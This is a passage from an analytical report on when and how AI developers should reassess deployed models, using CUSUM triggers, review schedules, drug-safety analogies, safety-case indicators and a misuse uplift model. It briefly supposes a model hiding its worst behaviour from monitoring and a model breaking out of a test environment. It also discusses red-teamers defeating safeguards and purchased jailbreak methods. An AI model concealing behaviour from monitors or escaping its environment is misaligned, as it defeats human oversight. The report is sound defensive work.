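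### People who moved quickly

Many forecasters underestimated AI progress, but some did not. By Todd's scoring, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. These leaders see unreleased models and benefit when investors expect rapid progress, so their record does not show that they weigh evidence better than other people. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly, also did better than most forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described.

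Some observers also changed their minds without waiting for a new model. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November assessment of Anthropic "updated many towards shorter timelines". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better versions of themselves. He does not specify how many people changed their views or by how much.

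Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his view because he had already made the major ones. He argues that anyone who needed a large revision in November must have made a mistake earlier. That is not always true, because strong new evidence can justify a large change in a belief that was reasonable the day before, and METR had seen confidential data.

Much of the evidence was public before METR's report. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had put it at about 1.7. METR's estimate was about 1.9, so anyone who had followed the earlier figures needed to update only slightly. Yet by Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Some of the people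 who reacted strongly to METR's report had probably paid too little attention to the smaller signs before it.

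## When should new evidence trigger a reassessment?

A developer should reassess a model when the findings since the last assessment are important taken together, even if none is important alone. It should also reassess by a fixed date, in case its monitoring has missed something. Statisticians who monitor factories and medicines have developed methods for choosing many of the numbers that both rules need.

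### Adding up weak signals

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, puts the chance that it has some dangerous ability at 1%. The developer promises to reassess if any single new finding has a likelihood ratio of 3 or more. Over the next few months, five independent findings arrive, each with a ratio of 1.5. None reaches the threshold, so nobody reassesses. But the combined ratio is about 7.6 (1.5⁵), which by Bayes' rule raises the probability from 1% to 7.1%.

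Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch these findings, but it would also force a reassessment after every minor result. It also would not count reassuring evidence. A finding with a ratio of 2/3 cancels one with a ratio of 1.5, so a month with one of each should leave the estimate unchanged.

Multiplying the ratios can also give a badly wrong answer when several reports describe the same incident. Suppose a rival's model breaks out of a test environment, and Heron's developer reads about it in the rival's own post, two newspapers, a regulator's statement and a newsletter. An assessor who treats these as five signals with a ratio of 1.5 each will again arrive at 7.1%. The correct answer is 1.5%, because there was only one incident.

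To avoid this error, the assessor should work out each report's ratio given the earlier ones. The newspapers would have covered the incident whether or not Heron was dangerous, so their reports have a ratio of 1. Many reports overlap only partly with earlier evidence. If two laboratories test Heron with similar methods, the second result might have a ratio of 1.5 on its own but only 1.2 after the first, because both tests could share a flaw. The assessor therefore needs to log where each finding came from.

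*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as unresolved the question of whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many. The answer probably depends on the purpose of the count. If a badly written tool description leads Heron to delete files for 40 customers, there are 40 harms to count. But the 40 cases provide little more evidence than one case would about how Heron behaves with other tools.

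### The CUSUM rule

Rules that look only at the latest observation go back to Walter Shewhart's work on factory quality control in the 1920s. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, note that such rules are easy to use but can be very slow to detect small changes, because they ignore all the earlier data. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed keeping a running total instead. His rule is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

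*S* = max(0, previous *S* + ln *L*)

Here *L* is the likelihood ratio of the latest observation, and ln is the natural logarithm. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. The rule raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold, *h*. The five findings above add about 0.41 each, for a total of 2.03, so with a threshold of 2 the rule would have raised an alarm at the fifth.

The rule also works for counts of incidents. Suppose Heron normally causes two minor incidents a month, and its developer would worry if the rate rose to four. If incidents occur independently, the probability of *n* incidents in a month with an average rate *r* is e⁻ʳ*r*ⁿ/*n*!. Dividing the probability at *r* = 4 by the probability at *r* = 2 gives *L* = 2ⁿe⁻², so each month adds ln *L* = 0.693*n* − 2 to *S*. Three or more incidents raise *S*, and two or fewer lower it.

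| Month | Incidents | Added to *S* | *S* | Probability that the rate has risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 11% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 13% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.47 | 2.40 | 43% |

With *h* = 2, the alarm comes in month four. None of the four months looks alarming by itself. Even at the normal rate, about one month in 19 would have five or more incidents.

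The last column shows a Bayesian alternative that Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s. It tracks the probability that the change has already happened, here assuming a 1% chance at the start and a further 2% chance each month. A committee may find "43%" easier to discuss than "2.40", but the method requires an advance estimate of how often such changes occur, whereas CUSUM requires only the two rates.

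The zero in the formula keeps *S* from going negative, so a good record can't hide a recent deterioration. Without that limit, *S* would fall to about −7.4 after a year at two incidents a month. If the rate then doubled, *S* would rise by an average of 0.77 a month and take about a year to reach 2.

Researchers already use the method on AI systems. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes CUSUM as effective at catching subtle, gradual changes and cites a study that used it to look for declining performance on two sets of COVID-19 audio recordings. A developer could apply CUSUM to Heron's scores on a short weekly test.

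CUSUM is less suitable for a single disastrous event. In the example, all incidents count equally, so a stolen password and a stolen copy of Heron's weights would each add one to the month's total. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists severity-weighted incidents among the things to monitor after deployment. Above some level of severity, one incident should be enough to trigger a reassessment, as it can be under the EU's list of triggers. CUSUM is useful for the smaller events that such a list would miss.

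### Delay and false alarms

A lower threshold detects a real change sooner but raises more false alarms. According to Halme and Koivunen, when nothing has changed, CUSUM with threshold *h* runs for at least eʰ observations, on average, before a false alarm. For *h* = 2, that is only about seven months. This bound is very conservative, and the averages calculated directly for Heron's incident rates are longer. The table compares CUSUM with rules that use one month of data at a time.

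| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more incidents in one month | 19 months | 2.7 months |
| Six or more incidents in one month | 60 months | 4.7 months |
| CUSUM, *h* = 2 | 37 months | 3.3 months |
| CUSUM, *h* = 3 | About 110 months | 4.6 months |

CUSUM with a threshold of 3 detects the change about as fast as the six-incident rule, with roughly half as many false alarms. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Moustakides proved that no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

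The delay depends mostly on how much evidence each observation provides. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect when a language model starts making things up, explains why. Each observation after the change adds some evidence on average, and the rule must collect enough to keep false alarms rare. In that study, each token added about 3.5 units of evidence, measured on the same logarithmic scale as *S*. A month of Heron's incident counts adds 0.77. A developer that finds CUSUM too slow may therefore gain more from collecting better data, such as near misses or weekly test results, than from adjusting the threshold.

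The choice between the two CUSUM thresholds should depend on the burden of false alarms and the harm from late detection, the kind of comparison *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends for monitoring rules in general. Raising *h* from 2 to 3 prevents about one false alarm every 56 months but adds 1.3 months to the detection of each real change. If real changes happen about once every four years, the higher threshold is worth having only if a false alarm is worse than about six weeks of unnoticed extra risk. That is almost certainly not the case if an alarm leads to a two-day check by one member of staff, but it might be if every alarm requires a full risk report.

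These calculations assume that each month of delay adds the same amount of harm. If a model is spreading into more products every month, or an intruder is copying more data every hour, each month of delay may do more harm than the last. Halme and Koivunen describe Vincent Poor's version of CUSUM for such cases. If each month of delay does 20% more harm than the one before, the rule adds 0.18 (ln 1.2) to the total every month. A month with three incidents then adds 0.26 instead of 0.08. The developer would need a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare, but the rule would give more weight to avoiding very long delays.

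All these figures also depend on knowing the normal rate. If Heron's true rate was always three incidents a month, CUSUM with *h* = 2 would raise a false alarm about every seven months instead of every 37. Six months of records with 12 incidents cannot rule out a rate that high. A new model has no record, so its developer has to start with an earlier model's rate and correct it as data comes in.

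### Calendar or event-driven reviews

A developer with good alarms might seem not to need scheduled reviews. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) examines a similar choice in engineering, between correcting a drifting machine at regular intervals and correcting it only when it has drifted too far. In the paper's simplest case, the second method did three times as well for the same number of corrections.

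To apply the result to risk, let *x* be the difference between a model's true risk and its published rating. Suppose a review sets *x* to zero, and *x* then moves at random, going up or down by a small step *s* with equal probability in each short interval. We can choose the units of *x* so that *s*² equals the length of the interval in months. The expected value of *x*² then grows by 1 each month.

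With a review every *T* months, the expected squared error rises steadily from 0 to *T* and then drops back to 0, so it averages *T*/2.

Now suppose the developer reviews the rating only when *x* reaches *d* or −*d*. Averaging over an upward and a downward step gives two useful facts:

½[(*x* + *s*)² + (*x* − *s*)²] = *x*² + *s*²

½[(*x* + *s*)⁴ + (*x* − *s*)⁴] = *x*⁴ + 6*x*²*s*² + *s*⁴

By the first equation, *x*² grows by an average of 1 per month. It goes from 0 to *d*² between reviews, so reviews are *d*² months apart on average.

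In the second equation, *s*⁴ is negligible when the steps are small, so *x*⁴ grows on average by 6*x*² times the elapsed time. Between reviews, *x*⁴ goes from 0 to *d*⁴, so the squared error added up over that time averages *d*⁴/6. Dividing by the average time between reviews, *d*², gives an average squared error of *d*²/6. If the developer chooses *d* so that reviews are as frequent as before, *d*² = *T* and the average squared error is *T*/6.

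With reviews every six months on average, the squared error is 3 under the calendar and 1 under the event-driven rule. A developer using only a calendar would have to review every two months to do as well. Some calendar reviews happen when the risk has hardly moved, and at other times large errors go uncorrected until the next one. Åström and Bernhardsson also report an advantage of a factor of 4.7, but that compares the event-driven rule with a controller that spreads each correction over time. A developer can correct a rating at once, so the factor of 3 is the relevant one.

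#### When monitoring is imperfect

The calculation assumes that the developer sees *x* at every moment, which is impossible. Checking less often does limited damage. Åström and Bernhardsson's approximation for checks at intervals of *a* months is:

*d*² × [1/6 + (5/6) × *a*/(*a* + *d*²)]

With *d*² = 6 and monthly checks, the squared error rises from 1 to about 1.7, still well below 3. Developers also need to finish one review before they start another. *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* finds that event-driven control can beat periodic control even with a minimum time between corrections. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) extends the advantage to some systems with two linked variables, such as position and speed.

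Blind spots in monitoring are more serious. Suppose monitoring can detect only a share *q* of the drift, measured by its contribution to the squared error, while a full review finds everything. The detectable part still contributes *qT*/6. The hidden part grows until something else triggers a review, and because event-driven reviews come at irregular intervals, it builds up during the long ones. For a random walk, the average squared interval is 5*T*²/3, so the hidden part contributes (1 − *q*) × 5*T*/6. The total is *T*(5 − 4*q*)/6.

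| Share of the drift that monitoring detects | Squared error, review every 6 months | Squared error, event-driven reviews at the same average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Event-driven reviews are therefore better only if monitoring detects more than half of the drift. Probably no developer can count on this yet, given how long Anthropic's incidents and missing filters lasted before the company dealt with them.

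More ambitious monitoring might eventually raise the share. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that continually estimates a deployed system's risk from its behaviour. The software predicts what the system will do, measures the prediction error, and attributes persistent errors to the system's data, hardware or model. It separates quick changes in behaviour from slow changes in the underlying risk, so brief unusual behaviour does not move the long-term estimate much. Banerjee and Raju prove that the method works under stated assumptions and illustrate it with an example. But users would still have to decide how harmful each outcome is and how much risk to accept, and the software would have little evidence to work with if a model hid its worst behaviour.

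Unlike a random walk, real risk also has trends. If a model's abilities improved at a perfectly steady rate, the error would reach *d* at regular intervals, and scheduled reviews would coincide with those triggered by new evidence. Scheduled reviews suit steady, predictable growth, but a developer that also faces surprises needs triggered reviews as well.

### How long can a developer wait?

The calendar should set the longest time a developer can go without a reassessment, whatever its alarms show. That limit depends on how fast AI is improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. After *t* months, they have grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6):

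| Time since the last assessment | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

A developer can also base its schedule on how much growth in time horizons it is willing to tolerate. To reassess before they have grown by a factor of *m*, it must do so within 3.6 × log₂*m* months, or 7.2 months for a factor of 4. An annual review would be far too slow for that limit. Anthropic's rules can leave an event out of its risk reports for about seven months, during which time horizons could grow almost fourfold.

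These figures describe the best available models over time, not a single model after its release. Heron's own time horizon might barely change in six months if its developer doesn't change it. The calendar limit therefore matters most for reports on all of a company's models, including the new ones it uses internally. It also matters somewhat for older models, because tools and methods that outsiders develop for the newest models often work on earlier ones.

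The trend is fairly secure, although the time horizon of any particular model is not. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in the current doubling time would put six months' growth between 2.9 and 3.6 times, which would hardly affect the schedule. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Basing the interval between reviews on the doubling time is therefore safer than waiting for a model to reach a particular number of hours.

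The same growth in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship was much more regular outside that range. The best models now manage tasks of many hours, so each new doubling should reflect a more consistent gain in ability than earlier doublings did.

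In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the METR trend greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. Naam compares extrapolations of the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, developers could wait longer between assessments of risks that depend on messy, open-ended work, such as automated research. A slower schedule would be harder to justify for hacking, which is more like METR's tasks, with their clear goals and quick feedback.

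Six months seems a reasonable upper limit on the time between full assessments, with a short set of tests at least every three months. If the doubling time fell to two months, allowing the same 3.2-fold growth between full assessments would require one about every three months (2 × log₂3.2 ≈ 3.4 months).

### Drug safety as a model

For decades, drug regulators have reviewed the safety of medicines both on a schedule and when warning signs appear. Trials before approval may involve a few thousand patients, too few to reveal a side effect that harms one in 50,000, so much of what doctors know about a drug's rarer harms comes from monitoring after it goes on sale.

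In the US, a drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days. It must also file periodic reports on everything it has received, every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. These reports are most frequent when the company knows least about the drug. Patients and doctors can report problems too, and all the reports go into a database.

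FDA staff and outside researchers then screen the database for patterns that no single report would show. A common tool is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given problem with the share for other drugs:

ratio = (reports of the problem ÷ all reports, for this drug) ÷ (reports of the problem ÷ all reports, for other drugs)

If 83 of a drug's 1,356 reports mention nausea, the share is 6.1%. If 1,489 of 53,789 reports on comparable drugs mention it, their share is 2.8%, and the ratio is about 2.2. Analysts often look more closely at a problem when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A high ratio does not prove that the drug causes the problem, because publicity may have encouraged patients to report it, or several reports may describe the same patient.

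The same calculation would work for AI incidents. If 24 of 400 reports about Heron involved unauthorised access to a computer, compared with 150 of 10,000 reports about other models, the ratio would be 4 (6% ÷ 1.5%). Nobody would need to know how many people use each model, because the ratio would stay the same if Heron's customers doubled and sent twice as many reports of every kind.

The ratio can also mislead, because it depends on how many other complaints a model attracts. If Heron then attracted 400 complaints about flattery, its share of unauthorised access reports would halve to 3% and the ratio would fall to 2, although its agents were breaking into just as many computers. A model worse than its rivals in every respect could have a ratio of 1 for every problem. Analysts should therefore use the ratio to find problems that stand out, and track the number of incidents separately.

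AI has few of the institutions that make this system work. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted way of collecting reports of AI near misses, and official definitions of an incident differ between jurisdictions. Without a common definition, a comparison between Heron and other models might reflect only what each company chose to report. AI incident reports also need more detail than drug reports. A tablet keeps the same composition for years, but Heron's version, scaffold and computing budget may change from one month to the next, so a report that leaves these out would be hard to use.

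An established regulator with a good method for one kind of product won't necessarily apply it to another. The drug system doesn't reliably extend even to medical AI. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after deployment, and they describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

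### Fatigue, gaming and growing use

Developers may object that triggers will overwhelm their staff with false alarms, which is a real danger when they monitor many things at once. If Heron's developer ran 20 separate CUSUMs with *h* = 2, each would raise a false alarm about every 37 months, so the developer would get one about every two months. Raising the threshold to 3 would lengthen that interval to five or six months. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that large numbers of alerts create a lot of work for the people who check them, and that this problem may grow as the systems do.

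A developer can keep the work manageable by making the first response small. It could assign each alarm to a named person, who would spend two days on it and then either start a full reassessment or record why none is needed, so that a later reviewer can check the reasoning. If the same alarm keeps recurring and is always dismissed for the same reason, either the threshold is wrong or the staff have stopped taking the alarm seriously.

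Reports from customers and staff should be able to trigger a reassessment, as well as automated alarms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Relying on alarms alone would miss many of the problems that monitoring was not designed to find.

Gaming a trigger is harder to prevent. A company that doesn't want to reassess could define incidents narrowly, set the normal incident rate too high, or divide one large update into several small ones. It could also never search its transcripts, which would keep its incident count at zero. A trigger based on raw counts would therefore penalise the companies that search most thoroughly.

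The developer can prevent some of this by publishing its definitions and its normal incident rate before monitoring starts, and by letting an outside evaluator approve any change. It can also divide the number of incidents by the number of transcripts its staff reviewed, so that reviewing more transcripts doesn't by itself make the model look more dangerous. Evaluators can check a random sample of transcripts for incidents the developer didn't count. The calendar limit protects against whatever these measures miss, since the developer cannot postpone the date by reporting fewer incidents.

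Incident counts also rise as more people use a model, even if it has not become more dangerous. CUSUM can allow for this by scaling the normal and worrying rates with use. If *m* is the month's use as a multiple of its original level, the rates become 2*m* and 4*m*, and the month adds 0.693*n* − 2*m* to the total. If Heron's use had grown by 10% a month during the four months in the first example, the same counts of 3, 4, 3 and 5 would have given *S* values of 0.08, 0.65, 0.31 and 1.12, with no alarm.

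But the developer should keep the raw count alongside the adjusted figure. If Heron's use tripled in a year while its incidents per user fell by half, the model would be safer to use but would cause 50% more incidents. The adjusted figure shows whether something about the model or its users has changed. The raw count is the better guide to how much harm the developer has to deal with, and a large enough rise in that count is a reason to reassess even if the model has not changed.

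## How can a safety case be kept current after release?

A developer can keep a safety case current by attaching measurements to its claims, so that a bad reading shows which parts of the argument no longer hold and who has to respond. A safety standard for self-driving vehicles already requires such measurements, but for frontier AI the method exists mainly as proposals and worked examples. The method does little good unless the developer has decided in advance what to do when a claim fails.

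In older industries, engineers maintain a safety case from early design until they retire the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises frontier AI researchers for concentrating on the decision to deploy. It points out that an aircraft is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

### From a measurement to a claim

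A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity tied to one claim in a safety case, with a limit beyond which the claim is in doubt. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how the safety standard UL 4600 uses these indicators. Lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, record past harm. Leading indicators, such as how often a fail-safe activates unexpectedly, can give warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

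*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AI. Its proposed system links the claims in a safety case to live measurements, and the paper demonstrates it on an argument about cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a partly automated system for revising a safety case over time.

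Suppose the safety case for Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, includes the claim that a filter checks every customer's conversation. The indicator is the share of conversations with a record from the filter, and the limit is 99.9%. When the developer launches the agent product in May, engineers forget to connect part of it to the filter, and the share falls to 97%.

The claim about the filter is now false. Two other claims depend on it: that a novice would need about 40 hours to get past Heron's safeguards, and that the expected harm from misuse is therefore below the developer's limit. The software marks all three as unsupported. It doesn't mark the claim that Heron's weights would be hard to steal, because that claim doesn't depend on the filter. It then alerts the engineer responsible for the filter, who has a day to connect the missing part or switch it off. It also alerts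 the manager who signed the safety case, who must decide whether the agent product can stay on sale in the meantime.

A developer learns much less from a good indicator reading than from a bad one, because the filter might check every conversation and still let most dangerous requests through. Ratiu and colleagues also doubt that engineers can attach an indicator to every claim in a large safety case. They suggest a second set of indicators to monitor the first. For example, if an accident happens when no leading indicator has crossed its limit, the engineers know that the first set has a gap. An AI developer could run the same check after every near miss.

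### How far confidence should move

Herd and Heinemann (2026) tested live updating in a driving simulator in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Their software had to recognise traffic cones at roadworks. In earlier tests it had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. During each simulated drive, a monitor recorded a violation whenever the software missed too large a share of nearby cones.

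The researchers used a rule that raises confidence gradually while the indicator stays within its limit and cuts it immediately after a violation. If they had added the new results to the old ones, their confidence would have changed very slowly. Ten missed cones in a row would have lowered the detection rate only from 95.7% to 95.3%.

They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* good results and *s* bad ones:

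belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

One good and one bad result give a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.5. After 49 of each, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. A single probability would be 50% in both cases, so it would not show whether there was little evidence or plenty of mixed evidence. A violation moves some of the belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

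This rule deliberately departs from Bayes' rule, so a developer using it might overreact to a few unlucky results. The developer could instead follow Bayes' rule and allow for the chance that the system has changed, as the methods in the previous section do.

Other industries have begun to connect monitoring with reassessment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a traffic cone detection system in which monitoring can trigger a new safety evaluation when conditions change, and another system that monitors medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities. Failure is easier to define for such specialized AI than for a general-purpose model.

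### Updates that each look harmless

Lee and colleagues offer a safety case pattern for systems that change continually, in which the main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. To support this claim, the developer shows that it controlled the update and can reverse it, that the new version did not do significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that all the indicators are within their limits. The developer also records who approved the revised safety case.

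Comparing each update only with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. Suppose Heron wrongly answers 20 of 500 dangerous test requests, or 4%, and each update adds another five wrong answers. The rise from 20 to 25 could easily be due to chance, and so could each later rise. After six updates Heron wrongly answers 50 requests, or 10%, yet no single comparison has shown a significant decline. A comparison with the first version would show it clearly. The developer should therefore compare each update with both the previous version and the last version it assessed in full.

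Lee and colleagues note that a developer may update its model without telling the companies that build products on it, so these companies cannot assume that the system they tested is the one their customers are using. They would need to run their own short tests regularly, even if they knew of no update.

The pattern is still largely untested. In their case study of an AI system that helps assess bids for government contracts, Lee and colleagues used a different pattern, designed for tasks with no agreed right answer.

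### An example for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how test results could lead to action. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm by helping novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

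Before release, experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each tester obtains and how long it takes. When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester but leaves the account open so that the search for other weaknesses can continue. It then adds the time a real user would need to get a new account to the tester's recorded time.

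The developer enters these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is:

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*)*f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* hours of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates the harm with and without the assistant, and the difference is the uplift. Safeguards add hours of work, so a person who gets past them reaches the same chance of success as someone with an unprotected model, but later.

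Testing continues after release, and the testers may use any new methods in circulation. If the developer predicts that the uplift will exceed the limit, it must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

#### When 40 hours becomes 10

Suppose a harmful project needs 20 pieces of help from Heron, each of which leads to 15 hours of work. The developer repairs every weakness within a day, so a novice has to defeat the safeguards again for each piece. Heron's testers take 40 hours on average to do this. The project therefore takes 20 × (15 + 40) = 1,100 hours, compared with 1,500 hours without Heron.

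Fifty people a year start such a project, and the share willing to spend at least *t* hours on it is e^(−*t*/200). Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage per year is then $500 million × e^(−*t*/200).

| Situation | Hours needed | Share who persist | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Heron | 1,500 | 0.06% | $0.3 million | – |
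| Safeguards take 40 hours to defeat | 1,100 | 0.4% | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| Safeguards take 10 hours to defeat | 500 | 8% | $41 million | $41 million |
| No safeguards | 300 | 22% | $112 million | $111 million |

When the testers' average falls from 40 hours to 10, the uplift rises about 23-fold, because many more people are willing to spend 500 hours than 1,100. If the developer's limit is $20 million, the uplift exceeds it once the average falls to about 17 hours. The developer can therefore use the testers' average as a leading indicator and set a first warning well above 17 hours.

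When Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeats every safeguard, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. On those figures, responding within a month is soon enough, although they call the month an arbitrary choice. Someone who starts Heron's project after the change and works 40 hours a week needs about 12 weeks to finish it. But a person who already has 16 of the 20 pieces could finish in two and a half weeks, so the developer shouldn't treat the whole month as safe.

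The dollar figures depend heavily on guesses. If people were willing to persist for an average of 400 hours instead of 200, the uplift would have been at the $20 million limit even with the 40-hour safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They also accept that the method does not suit harms that need only a few requests, because the developer could not react in time.

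### Where the evidence would come from

Paid testers will miss some problems. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses, brings in more people and can produce results within days. But someone who wants to exploit a weakness, or can sell it for more elsewhere, has no reason to report it. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer also buys methods on the black market once a novice could afford them. If a working method were on sale for $500, a novice could buy it and skip the 40 hours of work that Heron's testers needed.

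Incident databases mostly record harm that has already happened, and they omit whatever nobody reports, which probably includes most near misses. A lack of reports about Heron would therefore be weak evidence that it is safe.

Some developers publish threat reports on misuse they have detected and stopped. Readers can learn from these how real attackers behave, but each company decides what to publish and when, and it can describe only the people it caught. If a company banned 30 accounts this quarter and 10 the quarter before, misuse may have tripled or detection may have improved.

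A developer can analyse how customers use its model much sooner, since it already has the data. To protect privacy, software can sort conversations by topic and show staff only the totals for large groups. Staff would then notice if many customers began using Heron for a new kind of work, but they would miss rare, serious cases. If the software shows only topics with at least 1,000 conversations, 30 conversations about a weapon would be counted under a broader category. The four serious incidents that Anthropic found in its wider search amounted to about one per 120 million transcripts, and totals by topic would almost certainly have hidden them.

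Outside researchers test for things the developer didn't think of, but they may need months, and they usually can't study models that a company uses only internally. Many also lack the money for a search as thorough as the one that found the HAWK attack.

Buhl and colleagues describe how a response team might use a safety case after release. If, for example, someone posts a way around a model's safeguards on social media, the team could check whether the safety case already allows for it, which would help them decide whether the existing protections are sufficient.

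### When a new estimate changes nothing

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that many more could follow, but let the aircraft keep flying.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA orders airlines to remind pilots how to regain control |
| 3 December 2018 | The FAA completes its risk estimate |
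| 11 December 2018 | An FAA review board considers the estimate |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346 |
| 12 March 2019 | The FAA completes a new estimate |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the aircraft |

In December, the FAA estimated that there could be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over 30 years unless Boeing fixed a fault in the flight-control software. It assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when the software malfunctioned.

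Most of the predicted crashes lay far in the future, when the fleet would be much larger. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Boeing had delivered 387 aircraft by March, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so the chance of another crash in the seven months before the fix was roughly 2%. Officials could have seen that as a reason to wait, even though the predicted total sounds intolerable. Steve Dickson, who later headed the FAA, said the agency had made the estimate to help decide how quickly to require the fix. When the second aircraft crashed, Boeing was aiming to have the fix ready by 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

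But the 2% depended on the assumption about crews, which the House Transportation Committee considered far too optimistic. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. If one crew in ten would have failed, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 20%.

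The FAA had already issued its order to airlines and decided that Boeing must redesign the software, but it imposed no further restrictions in response to the estimate. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the fault. The Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded that the FAA had broadly followed its own process, HSToday reports. That process relied heavily on engineers' judgement, and the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet. A National Academy of Sciences review, ordered by Congress, recommended more systematic risk modelling, according to *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports*.

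#### Actions agreed in advance

A developer can avoid this kind of drift by choosing its response before it knows the result. Ratiu and colleagues list a range of responses for self-driving vehicles, from lowering their speed to restricting where they drive and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Heron's developer could adopt a similar scale:

| Testers' average time to defeat the safeguards | Who responds | What happens by default |
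|---|---|---|
| Below 30 hours | Head of safeguards | New tests within a week, and a search for the cause |
| Below 22 hours | Head of product | No new customers for the riskiest features |
| Below 17 hours | Chief executive | Only vetted customers keep access until new tests show that a repair has worked |

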